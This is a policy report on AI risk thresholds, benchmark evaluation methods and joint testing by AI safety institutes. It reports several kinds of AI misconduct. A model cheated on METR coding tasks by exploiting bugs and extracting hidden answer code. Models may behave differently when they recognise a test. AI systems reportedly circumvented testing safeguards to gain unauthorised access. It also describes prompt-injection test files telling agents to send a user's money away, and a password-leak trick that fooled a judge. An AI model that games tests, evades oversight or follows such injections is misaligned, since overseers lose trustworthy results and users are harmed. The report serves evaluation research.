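Most current documents on frontier AI cover some version of three dangers: people might use a model to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, they might use one to carry out cyber attacks, or they might lose control of an AI system, meaning that it acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot correct or stop it. The documents use similar headings for these dangers but include different things under them.

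The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 covers all three and adds harmful manipulation, the use of AI to distort what large numbers of people believe or do. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) explains that the code is a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cyber security and AI self-improvement. It treats nuclear and radiological weapons as a research topic without a threshold, and it no longer tracks persuasion. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, rewritten in February 2026, has thresholds for known chemical and biological weapons, for novel ones, for sabotage by models that people rely on heavily, and for automated research. It appears to have no separate threshold for cyber attacks. A government that asked both companies whether a model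 had crossed their cyber threshold might therefore get a usable answer only from OpenAI.

Loss of control is the hardest category to compare because it mixes what a model can do with what it tends to do, so two institutes could both report on "loss of control" without measuring any of the same things. OpenAI's threshold for self-improvement concerns how much a model speeds up AI research, and a perfectly obedient model could speed it up a great deal. Anthropic's threshold for sabotage also depends on how much access people have given the model.

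Some events also fit two categories. The Call for Control, published by the President of Finland, refers to AI systems that circumvented testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. That is a cyber attack if classified by harm, but it may be a loss of control if classified by cause, since the operators did not intend the break-in. The International AI Safety Report, to which expert delegations from some 30 countries contributed, classifies risks by cause, into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Institutes don't have to agree on which scheme is better if each one records both who or what started an event and what damage it did, because anyone can then sort the records either way.

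### What a usable threshold must state

Governments care most about risk, which the AI Act defines as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Nobody can yet measure the probability that a given model will contribute to a pandemic, so testers measure capability instead. A threshold that others can apply has to state six things:

- **The capability**, described as something the model can do or can help a person do, such as taking over a small company's network without human help.
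- **The test**, by name and version.
- **The test conditions**, including the tools, the time allowed, the effort put into elicitation, and whether the model's safeguards are on. Özcan and colleagues point out that anyone who downloads a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) can bypass its safeguards at little cost. A threshold for open release should therefore rest on tests with the safeguards removed.
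- **The number of runs.**
- **The decision rule**, which says what result counts as crossing and what happens when the result is unclear.
- **The action that follows**, with a named body to take it and a deadline.

The details of scoring and elicitation can go in a separate evaluation protocol, as long as the threshold refers to it. If any of the six is missing, two honest institutes can test the same model and disagree on whether it has crossed the threshold.

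### The thresholds of OpenAI, Anthropic and the EU

OpenAI's framework has two levels. A model is "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" if it could open up unprecedented new ones. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. In cyber security, a model can reach Critical by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a High model, and also during development for a Critical one.

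The framework is fairly clear about capabilities and actions, but it doesn't fix the tests, the number of runs or the decision rule in advance. An internal panel, the Safety Advisory Group, weighs the evidence and makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leaders. One threshold comes close to a measurable rule. A model reaches Critical for self-improvement if it helps to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and the pace lasts for several months. However, OpenAI can only observe this after it has happened.

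Anthropic describes its thresholds in a similar way. The one for known chemical and biological weapons covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree. The policy separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do, so its response to a crossed threshold depends partly on other companies. Earlier, in May 2025, the company applied stricter safeguards to its model Claude Opus 4 when test results were unclear. It had not established that the model had crossed the threshold, but it could not rule this out.

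Under the EU code, each developer defines levels of risk in terms of capabilities, makes them measurable, and includes at least one level that its model hasn't reached. The code specifies the form of these thresholds but not where to set them, so two companies can comply with very different ones. The AI Act itself sets one numerical threshold, presuming that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A regulator can apply that rule easily, but it measures the computation used in training rather than what the resulting model can do.

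In 2025, Özcan and colleagues found no commonly adopted standard for deciding whether to release a model with open weights, so one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release that way.

### What came of the Seoul ministers' plan

Governments have tried to close this gap before. At the Seoul summit, they planned to define shared thresholds in time for the Paris summit. The ministers at Seoul gave two examples of severe risks: models that help non-state groups obtain chemical or biological weapons, and models that evade human oversight. They did not specify a test or a level for either. The Paris summit produced no shared thresholds, and Özcan and colleagues report that some experts saw it as a missed opportunity.

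Neither the Call for Control nor any other later text by a group of governments appears to have supplied these thresholds. At the Seoul summit, 16 companies promised to set their own, and a government that wants to use a threshold today has to borrow one from a company.

### A worked example

The UK's AISI tests models on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. One version of a frontier model completed the attack in 3 of 10 runs, and a later version completed it in 6 of 10. If a roadmap set the threshold at half the runs, the earlier version would appear to be below it and the later one above.

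Ten runs are too few to support that conclusion. An exact 95% confidence interval gives the range of true success rates that are reasonably compatible with a result. For 3 successes in 10, the interval is about 7% to 65%. At a true rate of 7%, 3 or more successes would occur only about 2.5% of the time, and at 65%, 3 or fewer would be equally rare. For 6 successes in 10, the interval is about 26% to 88%. Both intervals contain the 50% threshold, so neither result shows which side of it the model is on. The runs also don't establish that the later version is better. If the two versions were equally capable and had nine successes between them, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 37% of the time.

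The rule would also often misclassify models. A model with a true success rate of 30% would reach five successes in ten runs about 15% of the time, and a model with a true rate of 60% would fall short about 17% of the time. More runs narrow the interval, but slowly. With 30 successes in 100 runs it is 21–40%, entirely below half, but with 60 in 100 it is 49.7–69.7%, which still just includes half.

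Drafters therefore have to decide how to treat an unclear result. If a model counts as having crossed the threshold unless the interval rules out a rate of 50% or more, two successes in ten are enough. If it counts as having crossed only when the whole interval lies above 50%, the model needs nine. The choice between these rules matters more than whether the figure should be 40% or 60%.

Half may be the wrong figure anyway, because a real attacker can often try again. Over ten independent tries, a 30% success rate becomes a 97% chance of getting in at least once. A more useful threshold might be at least 3 successes in 40 runs of the current version of the network attack, with the agreed tools and the model's safeguards off. If a model crossed it, the institute would inform the other institutes within seven days, and the developer would limit access until an outside evaluator had tested the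 safeguards. With two successes or fewer in 40, the upper end of the interval is at most 17%, so a model passes only when a success rate of 20% is implausible. These numbers are illustrative, but two institutes could apply the rule without consulting each other.

### Are fixed thresholds arbitrary?

One objection to such rules is that the real risk does not change between the second success and the third. Thresholds can also become outdated, since an attack that only some models can carry out this year may be easy for all of them next year. Defences also improve, so the same skill may later do less damage. A fixed threshold also gives developers a reason to test less thoroughly when a model is close to it.

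Most of this is true, and it applies to speed limits as well. A limit of 50 km/h is no more natural than one of 48, but with a limit in place, drivers and police know in advance what counts as speeding. Without an agreed threshold, governments would have to decide after seeing the result, when the developer has a financial stake in the release and its home government may want to protect a national champion. With open weights, that decision may come too late, because nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. Özcan and colleagues warn that the world might discover only after such a release that a model had crossed a dangerous threshold.

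Drafters can put the test in an annex with an expiry date, so that institutes replace it before it becomes too easy. A fixed reference point also helps. OpenAI measures research speed against the pace in 2024, so the standard does not rise as models improve.

The objection is strongest when a heavy penalty depends on a noisy result. It would be hard to justify keeping a model off the market because it succeeded in three runs out of 40 rather than two. The required action can instead become stricter as the evidence gets stronger. A first crossing of the threshold might only oblige the developer to give a second institute access for another 100 runs, with release restricted if that institute confirms the result.

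## Specifying a common evaluation method

A threshold works only if two institutes would run the test behind it in the same way. The closest thing governments have to a common method is *Best Practice*, which the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed in July 2026. It covers only existing automated evaluations, in which a tester gives a model a fixed set of questions or tasks (a benchmark) and software marks the answers, often with a second language model as the judge. These will probably be among the first tests that new evaluators run.

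### How the guidance builds on an American draft

Much of the method comes from NIST AI 800-2, a draft set of voluntary practices from NIST's AI institute. NIST released it on 30 January 2026 and took comments until the end of March, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft's three parts cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. The Network's guidance follows the first two parts and often refers readers to the draft for detail. It has no section on analysis, although the Network asks for uncertainty estimates.

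The Network gave more space to elicitation than the NIST draft did. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) lists the draft's four principles for designing a protocol as comparability, external validity, cost control and performance optimisation. The Network kept the first three as principles and moved performance optimisation into its own section, called capability elicitation.

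NIST doesn't appear to have issued a final version. A roadmap that adopts the Network's guidance should therefore name the version of both documents. Otherwise, a US revision to the NIST document could change the method without the other signatories noticing.

### Choosing what to measure

Evaluators first write down why they are running the test. They then define the measurement construct, the specific ability under test, precisely enough to make clear what it excludes. "Cyber skill", for example, is too broad because a model may be good at finding software flaws but bad at exploiting them. The Network asks evaluators to measure such components separately.

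The next check is construct validity, which is whether the test measures the ability it is meant to. A multiple-choice exam in virology shows what a model knows, but it is only indirect evidence that the model could help someone in a laboratory. External validity is whether the result holds under real conditions. Companies that follow the EU's code of practice already have to demonstrate external validity.

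These early choices may matter more than later ones. The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), an American civil rights group, tried out the NIST draft on models that recommend homes to buyers, looking for racial bias. NFHA concluded in its *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) that the highest-stakes decisions are about what to measure, because a well-run evaluation can still miss the harms that matter most.

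To choose a benchmark, evaluators survey the public ones, record what each is said to measure and, where possible, read the questions. They should avoid saturated benchmarks, on which the best models all score too high to be told apart. They also need to consider contamination, because a model trained on the questions may score higher than it would on new ones. Keeping the questions or answers private helps prevent this. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes an American programme that tests models on data they were not trained on.

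Benchmarks can also contain mistakes. The Princeton University researchers found grading errors in τ-bench, a test of customer service agents. An agent that was rightly confident it had solved a task looked overconfident if the answer key was wrong. When the researchers removed tasks with known errors, almost every agent scored better at predicting its own failures.

The Network wants evaluators to justify automated marking, since it can lead them to test abilities that are easy for a machine to score. They should also compare the judge model's marks with human marks on a representative sample. NFHA found such checks essential, because people reading the raw data caught invented answers and faulty prompt templates that the automated scoring had missed. NFHA also warned that a provider may withdraw the judge model, which breaks the evaluation. This is a serious problem for a roadmap, since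 institutes that use different judge models may no longer score in the same way. The protocol should specify the judge model's exact version and how institutes will test a replacement.

### The same scoring, but not always the same prompts

The Network's most important distinction is between how a model generates its answers and how evaluators score them. Evaluators should always use the same criteria and the same graders for every model, so that the scores are comparable. They may have to use different prompts and settings for different models, depending on what they want to know.

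Suppose model A scores 60% and model B scores 40% on a test that uses the same prompt for both. With the best prompt testers can find for each model, A scores 62% and B scores 70%. A hospital that will use the original prompt should buy A. A government that wants to know what a skilled attacker could get out of either model should worry more about B. Both comparisons are sound, but a report that gives only one pair of scores, without saying how the testers chose the prompts, will mislead one of these readers.

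If the prompts can differ between models, the scores may also partly measure the testers' effort, for example when testers spend a week on one model and an afternoon on the other. The Network asks evaluators to record every change they make and why, but it doesn't limit the effort they spend on changes. A common method should set limits, such as a maximum number of prompt versions and hours of staff time per model.

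### Elicitation

Elicitation involves trying many prompts and keeping the best, which can make a model look more capable than it is. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving any given item with each of ten prompts. If the results are independent, the best of the ten will score about 61% on average on a 50-item test through luck alone. The Network therefore tells evaluators to refine prompts on one set of items and report results on another, and it counts failure to do this among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

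As a rule of thumb, the Network suggests using two to five items for exploring by hand, 70–80% of the items for tuning, and 20–30% for the final result. Using fewer items for the final result makes it less precise. If a benchmark has 200 items and the evaluator keeps 50 for the final result, a score of 50% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way, compared with 7 points on all 200. Drafters would do better to set a minimum number of items for the final test, because that number determines how precise the result is.

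Evaluators also have to record the settings, including reasoning effort (how much computation the model spends on a problem before answering), whether safeguards were on, and which company served the model. The same model can perform differently on two companies' servers. Even with the randomness setting at zero, a model may give different answers to the same question, so evaluators should run each item several times. They must report whether they scored each try separately or counted an item as a success if any try succeeded.

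### Running, logging and debugging

Evaluators number each version of a test and try it on a few items before paying for a full run. They keep complete logs of what the tested model and the judge did, along with the model version, the exact code and all the settings. Without these records, nobody can work out why two results differ.

Evaluators debug throughout the run, largely by reading transcripts. A model that refused to answer gets the same zero as one that didn't know the answer, and only the transcript shows the difference. Models may also behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. The Network asks evaluators to report any sign of this in the transcripts, but warns that a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

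A faulty server can lower a model's score as well. To detect this, evaluators compare early results with the developer's published scores or other evaluations and investigate large gaps. This is sensible, but an evaluator who keeps looking for bugs until the score matches the developer's claim provides little independent check on that claim. A roadmap could require evaluators to report every rerun and the reason for it.

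It could also require preregistration, in which evaluators write down their experiments and get them approved before starting work on the model. The Network describes this as best practice in its glossary, but no step in the guidance includes it. Preregistration would matter most for tests that can trigger restrictions, because it stops anyone from choosing the scoring rule after seeing the results.

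### The February consensus and the open questions

The guidance grew out of eight points of agreement that AISI set out on the Network's behalf in February 2026:

- Evaluators should state what they are testing for before they begin.
- They should describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the evaluation, at least in principle.
- They should test either a model's best performance or its expected performance in real use, depending on the objective.
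- They should check the quality of their work, for example by reading transcripts, even when money is short.
- They should describe each evaluation separately, including the elicitation.
- They should make the main findings understandable to non-specialists.
- They should give uncertainty estimates and use realistic test conditions.
- They should consider how models perform in different languages and cultures.

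These points are too general to ensure that two institutes get the same result, though it is useful that ten members as different as the United States, Kenya and the EU accept them. The July guidance supplies much of the missing detail but has no step on languages or cultures, which is a strange omission because poorer countries will depend on tests that others run.

The Network also listed five open questions, most of which its members have since answered individually. One was whether evaluations should start from a risk model, a theory of how the ability under test could lead to harm. The EU AI Office's safety unit has written about which risks an evaluation addresses, according to the Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?*. The Canadian institute addressed the question of disclosure, favouring openness by default with exceptions for dangerous details.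 It also touched on how flexible report templates should be, calling templates useful as long as they can fit different kinds of evaluation.

The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) recommends testing systems in realistic environments and measuring both their results and how they reached them, according to a summary by AISI.

According to AISI, the French institute, INESIA, advises evaluators who are short of time, computing power and expertise to first ask which decision a test will inform, who will make that decision, and what results would change the next step. They can postpone the test if no plausible result would change anything. Evaluators should then start with light tests and go deeper only where they find a signal.

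This is good advice for an institute with a small budget, but a light test can easily miss a rare success. If a model's attack succeeds in one try out of ten, five tries will show no success about 59% of the time. With 20 tries, that falls to 12%. An institute that uses a light test should therefore report how rare a success the test could have detected. The Network still treats as open the question of which parts of its guidance a poorly funded evaluator should put first.

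### What the guidance leaves out

The Network excluded several kinds of evaluation, and they match the risks that worry governments rather closely.

| Left out of the guidance | What it would show | Related concern of governments |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of AI agents | Whether a model can complete long tasks with tools | Cyber attacks without human help, and agents that exceed their instructions |
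| Adversarial testing of safeguards | How easily users can get past a model's protections | Deliberate misuse |
| Tests of tendencies | How likely a model is to behave in a certain way | Loss of control |
| Studies of help to human users | Whether people do better with the model than with, say, an internet search | Help for groups seeking chemical or biological weapons |
| Expert assessment | Whether a model performs specialised tasks at a professional level | Weapons and advanced cyber attacks |

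The table includes both risks that ministers singled out at Seoul. The American government's draft advice to developers, in NIST's *Guidelines* (2024), deals with deliberate misuse. The automated tests in the Network's guidance are relevant to these risks mainly because they show what a model knows. The simulated network attack from the previous section's example is an agent test, so the only international guidance on method doesn't properly cover it.

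The Network has a reasonable defence. Many of its practices, such as keeping logs and separating tuning from final results, apply to agents too. It refers readers to other protocols for the rest, and agents are next on its list of topics. But its members already had some experience to draw on. Japan AISI's *Evaluation reports for the 2nd and 3rd joint testing exercise* shows that they had tested agents together and published the results in July 2025.

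The guidance also excludes building new tests and interpreting results. American documents partly fill both gaps. In August 2026 NIST released a draft framework for organisations that want to build their own evaluations, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). For interpretation, NIST published a statistical report, AI 800-3, which separates a model's accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from its likely accuracy on similar ones, and demonstrates the method on 22 models and three benchmarks. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) suggests that the Network's practices can make results easier to interpret. This is probably true, but other governments still have no agreed way of interpreting them.

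### One model, three time horizons

A measurement from June 2026 shows how much can depend on one missing rule. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the test had over 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day.

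The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using a strategy that the task disallows, instead of solving the task as intended. In one case the model extracted hidden source code detailing the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval: 5 to 40 hours). Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours, and leaving out those attempts gave 71 hours (interval: 13 to 11,400 hours).

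Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take a person 20 hours, solving three honestly, cheating on four and failing three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 50% if the tester excludes the four attempts that involved cheating. The same ten attempts can therefore put the model's time horizon below 20 hours, above it or exactly at it, depending on how the tester treats cheating.

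METR's highest figure is about 24 times its lowest. If time horizons doubled every five months, as AISI found for cyber tasks, that gap would equal almost two years of progress. If a roadmap set a threshold at 40 hours, a normal working week, the model would fall below it under METR's usual rule and above it under the other two.

None of the three rules is obviously right. A model that cheats might have been able to solve the task honestly, so counting cheating as failure can understate its ability. Counting it as success credits the model with work it did not do. Excluding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks. METR considers none of the figures robust. It concluded from the long-term trend and from other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks.

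Two evaluators could follow the Network's guidance and still report 11.3 and 270 hours. The Network mentions cheating in its section on debugging, where it recommends cutting off internet access and using software to scan transcripts. It doesn't say how to score a cheating attempt once the evaluator has found one. That rule belongs in the scoring part of the evaluation protocol, and evaluators need to settle it before the test. A clause might read:

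An attempt counts as cheating if the model exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a method forbidden for the task. The evaluator counts cheating as failure in the main result. It also reports two other results, one that counts cheating as success and one that leaves out cheating attempts, and explains how it detected cheating. If the three results fall on different sides of a threshold, the evaluator treats the outcome as unclear, repairs the affected tasks and tests again. The evaluator gives all models the same instructions about which methods are forbidden.

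Without the provision on unclear outcomes, counting cheating as failure could make a model look safer the more it cheats. The clause fixes part of the prompt because METR believes the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often models cheat. Testers could still adapt the rest of the prompt to each model.

### Is it too early to standardise?

A common method can also make the mistakes of a young science permanent. Once institutes have built software around a test and collected years of scores, changing it is expensive and breaks the comparison with older results. The Canadian AI Safety Institute warns that overly rigid approaches to reporting may encourage gaming or limit innovation. When NIST outlined a possible standard for AI testing in 2025, it asked readers to point out any content "not ready for standardization". Others are moving ahead with standards. In April, Tao (2026) reported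 on one proposal in *Singapore proposes global standard to test generative AI systems to build trust*.

The focus on average accuracy may be one of these mistakes. An agent that completes 70% of its tasks may always fail at the same ones, which users can learn to avoid, or it may fail unpredictably, so that nobody can rely on it for anything important. Its average accuracy is the same in both cases. The Princeton University researchers tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs and found that accuracy had risen steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, while reliability had improved only marginally. They call these findings preliminary. They asked NIST to make reliability a principle of protocol design, but the Network's guidance, published about four months later, doesn't include it among its principles. If governments had turned that guidance into a binding standard, institutes might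 have gone on comparing averages for years.

Governments can avoid much of this danger by standardizing reporting before they standardize tests. Any evaluator can state the model version, prompts, number of tries, scoring rule and safeguards, whatever test it uses. If it also keeps the result of every run, other researchers can later calculate reliability, even if the evaluator never considered it, and rescore the results when opinions about cheating change. Several of the Network's eight points already concern reporting, so agreement should be achievable. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues for going further by releasing results for each question in a standard form.

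Reporting rules can become outdated too, since a template designed for exam questions may have no place to record an agent's tools. They also don't settle which of METR's three figures a government should act on. Where a threshold triggers an action, the signatories have to choose a scoring rule, even if the science is unsettled. If they put the rule in the same expiring annex as the test, a bad choice will at least end when the annex expires.

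## Checking that institutes get the same result

Two institutes can follow the same written method differently, and they may notice only when they run the same test and compare results. The Network has published three joint testing exercises, partly to find such differences. Seismologists and national measurement laboratories have compared results this way for decades, and AI institutes could copy some of their procedures.

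| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who ran the tests | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Languages: Singapore, with separate runs by Japan and Australia. Cyber: United Kingdom | Fraud and data leaks: Singapore, with variations by France and South Korea. Cyber: United Kingdom, EU, Australia |
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B (cyber: Mistral Large only) | Two unnamed models in each strand |
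| Tests | School maths, reading comprehension, multilingual exam questions | Up to 699 prompts per language on five kinds of harm; 40 hacking tasks and a French set of 13,000 cyber prompts | 156 fraud and data-leak tasks per language; 119 hacking tasks |
| Languages | 14, in one test | 10 | 9 |

### The 2024 pilot

The first exercise was a trial run for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' opening meeting in San Francisco. According to the Network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, the American, British and Singaporean teams chose easy public benchmarks that they knew were probably saturated, because they wanted to study the process of joint testing, not the model.

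On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, all three teams put eight worked examples in the prompt and had the model reason step by step. Singapore's team got a score of 89.9%, Britain's 94.8% and the American team 96.4%. The teams then shared their code and read the transcripts together. They traced the gap to how their software extracted the final answer from the model's text and to their limits on its length. After they fixed these problems, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%. A government that had seen only the first three scores could have looked for the cause of the gap in the model.

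The second benchmark, SQuAD 2.0, tests whether a model can answer questions about a passage and recognise when the passage doesn't contain the answer. Its F1 score combines precision (roughly, how much of the given answer is right) and recall (roughly, how much of the right answer it includes). The United States scored 82.7, Singapore 77.5 and Britain 73.3. Here the teams had deliberately written different prompts. The Americans spent extra time improving theirs and had the model reason before answering, while the other two gave it basic instructions. Debugging could not remove this gap, because the teams had put different amounts of work into elicitation. The Network found it more informative to report the range of scores across prompting strategies.

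Only the American team ran the third benchmark, which covers 14 languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the team's worked examples of reasoning were in English for every language, so some of the difference may have come from the test. The Network concluded that it needed native speakers and made languages the main subject of its next exercise.

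### Languages and automated judges

*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the members translated more than 6,000 prompts into nine languages, including French, Japanese, Kiswahili and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards). People who knew each language then marked whether the models' responses were acceptable. The average acceptability rate was 85.1% for one model and 73.7% for the other, and acceptability was slightly lower in most languages than in English. The gap was sometimes larger for jailbreaking. In Japan's own analysis, attacks on one model succeeded 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English.

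A language model other than the two under test also marked every response, so that the members could check its marks against those of the human annotators. The marks differed on 18.9% of the Japanese responses, 15.0% of the Telugu ones and 10.6% of the Mandarin ones. The rate was between 6% and 9% for Farsi, French and Korean, and 5% or less for the other four languages.

Those averages hide the errors that matter most. On one set of 400 Japanese prompts, human annotators found 81 unacceptable responses from the first model and 30 from the second. The judge caught 41 and 11 of them. Across both models, it missed more than half of the unacceptable responses, although it never marked an acceptable one as unacceptable. Yet it agreed with the annotators on whether a response was acceptable 90% of the time for the first model and 95% for the second. An institute that publishes only this agreement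 rate can make a poor safety test look reliable.

Responses that opened with a warning but then gave the harmful information misled the judge most often. In a French test, a model told to keep the password "Delta012" secret replied that it couldn't reveal the password but could remind the user that it was not "Delta012", and the judge counted the secret as kept.

Human judgments also varied. Korean reviewers sometimes changed their minds when they reread the same response. A French annotator and an English one gave opposite marks to very similar answers about disabling copyright protection because they disagreed about how much detail made an answer usable. The Canadian team found that one prompt treated copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* as a violation, although this was not a crime in Canada, where the copyright had expired. An agreed answer key would therefore have to specify which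 country's law applies.

The annotators in this exercise could also see the judge's verdicts, which may have made them more likely to agree. Japan suggested hiding the verdicts in future, and in the third exercise the organisers kept them on a separate sheet.

Japan and Australia ran the tests independently, in Japanese and Mandarin, to see whether a different computing environment would change the results. This part of the exercise came closest to a real comparison between institutes, but the main findings don't include how well these runs matched Singapore's.

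In the cyber strand, the British institute ran both benchmarks, with ten attempts at each task, and Japan and South Korea supplied translations. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) gives no success rates, but reports that agreeing on prompts and using one software framework from the start saved time that members would otherwise have spent reconciling their logs. These steps were a direct response to the pilot's problems. Because one institute produced all the results, the strand couldn't show whether a second would have obtained the same ones.

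### Agents

The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) announced the results of the third exercise on 17 July 2025, to accompany a Network meeting in Vancouver. All the members took part except the United States. The published report gives no reason for the absence, but it credits the American institute with the version of one hacking benchmark that the others used. The United States stayed in the Network, and its institute hosted the members in San Diego that December, according to NIST. The Network doesn't appear to have published a fourth exercise.

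*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes both strands. In the first, two models acted as agents with simulated tools such as email and banking. Some tasks were openly malicious. Others were harmless but led the agent to a file containing hidden instructions, for example to send the user's money to a stranger. A third group of harmless but ambiguous tasks included a request to email a colleague when two people had the same name.

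One agent handled between 33% and 57% of the tasks safely, depending on the language, and the other between 14% and 35%. These rates are hard to interpret because a pass meant different things in different tasks. An agent passed a malicious task by refusing it, but failed a harmless task if it refused or couldn't use a tool. An agent could also pass because it was incompetent. The Canadian team found that both agents resisted hidden instructions better in Farsi than in English, and suspected that they were worse at following any instructions in Farsi. If so, the agents will become less safe in Farsi as they improve. Seah and colleagues recommend reporting a separate pass rate for each type of task.

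Automated judges did worse than in the previous exercise. One disagreed with the human annotators on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* puts the averages at about 23% and 28%, and concludes that such judges cannot yet reliably replace people in assessing what agents do. The judges were too lenient in most languages, but both were stricter than the human annotators in Mandarin, so an institute can't correct their scores by subtracting a fixed number of points.

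In the cyber strand, Britain, the EU and Australia tested which settings change a score. They gave two open models 40 professional-level hacking tasks from the benchmark Cybench and 79 easier ones from another, Intercode. They ran each task ten times, then varied one setting at a time.

Most settings mattered less than the teams had expected. Neither changing the prompt nor removing a single tool significantly affected success. Raising the limit on how much text an agent could process from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (words or parts of words) produced almost no extra successes. The choice of benchmark mattered most. With the standard prompt, the stronger model succeeded in about 68% of attempts on Intercode and 11% on Cybench.

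The number of attempts at each task also mattered. On Intercode, one model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others for 39 of the 79 tasks, and the other did so for 45. Two institutes that each ran every task once could therefore disagree about many tasks without either making a mistake. The uncertainty shrank over the first five attempts and then levelled off.

Faults in the test caused some of the failures. One prompt told the agent to open "encrypt.txt" when the file was actually named "encrypt.py", which directly caused four of ten attempts to fail. A search found signs of such faults in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. The agents could sometimes work around a fault, but the true success rates may still have been higher than those reported.

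The report contains an error that shows why outside checking is useful. In its analysis, raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, hurt Model E's performance and left Model F's largely unaffected. Model E's average Intercode score fell by about 39% between the lowest and highest settings. The key findings swap the two models, and UK AISI repeats the mistake in its summary. Readers cannot rerun the test because the authors withheld the models' names.

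Only the 2024 pilot appears to have published several institutes' scores on the same test side by side. The members learned a good deal about method from the later exercises, but they mostly divided the work instead of duplicating it.

### The seismologists and the nuclear test ban

In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a Group of Scientific Experts to work out how countries could jointly detect underground nuclear tests, although governments were far from agreeing to ban them. The group's mandate stopped it from judging whether its system would be good enough to verify a ban, which made it easier for American and Soviet scientists to work together. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes showed similar restraint in its second exercise, when it warned readers not to treat the results as evidence that a model was unsafe or fit for release.

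The seismologists ran three worldwide technical tests, each covering every step from the recording station to the final list of events.

The first, in late 1984, involved 37 countries and 75 stations. Stations reported the arrival time and strength of each signal in short messages sent over a network built for weather reports. Messages from some regions didn't arrive reliably. The data centres often couldn't tell from the numbers alone which signals belonged to the same earthquake, and nobody could check a station's reading without seeing its recording. The group therefore redesigned the system so that stations would share the recorded waveforms.

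In the main part of the second test, in spring 1991, 34 countries ran 60 stations for six weeks. Four data centres, in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Washington, processed the recordings and tried to agree on a common list of events. Reconciling their separate lists took a great deal of work. National teams had to pick out signals by hand, and too many of the stations were in Europe and North America. The group responded by replacing the four centres with one. A core of primary stations would send it continuous data, and it would request recordings from auxiliary stations when needed.

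The third test used that design. It began at full scale in January 1995 with a prototype centre near Washington, and about 60 countries eventually took part. Talks on the test ban treaty had begun a year earlier, so diplomats could watch a working system while they negotiated the text. The treaty opened for signature in September 1996 and provides for 50 primary and 120 auxiliary seismic stations on the same two-level plan. It has not entered into force, but its monitoring network is operating.

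The Network completed three exercises in nine months, while the seismologists needed eight years to reach their first. But the seismologists repeated the same task with a better design each time, so anyone could see whether the changes had worked, whereas the Network changed the subject with every exercise. It has never rerun the 2024 comparison to find out whether its members now get matching scores on the first attempt. A roadmap could schedule a rerun, which would take few resources, and I think it would be more informative than a fourth exercise on a new topic.

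The seismologists' group also included both superpowers, whereas the Network has no Chinese member. China could take part in a technical comparison without joining the Network, for example by running an agreed test on an open model and publishing the result.

### How measurement laboratories compare themselves

Every industrial country has a national institute that maintains its standards for quantities such as mass, length and voltage. In October 1999 the directors of the institutes of 38 countries signed the CIPM Mutual Recognition Arrangement, named after the international committee that oversees the metric system. The arrangement is meant to let countries rely on one another's measurements. It is based on key comparisons, in which several institutes measure the same thing.

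A pilot institute writes the protocol and sends an object, such as a metal weight, from one participant to the next. Each institute reports a value and an uncertainty before it sees anyone else's. The pilot usually measures the object again along the way or at the end, to check that it hasn't changed. The pilot then calculates a reference value from the reports, often an average in which more precise results count for more. Each institute gets a degree of equivalence, which is its difference from the reference value together with the uncertainty of that difference. These go into a public database, even when an institute's result is far from the reference value.

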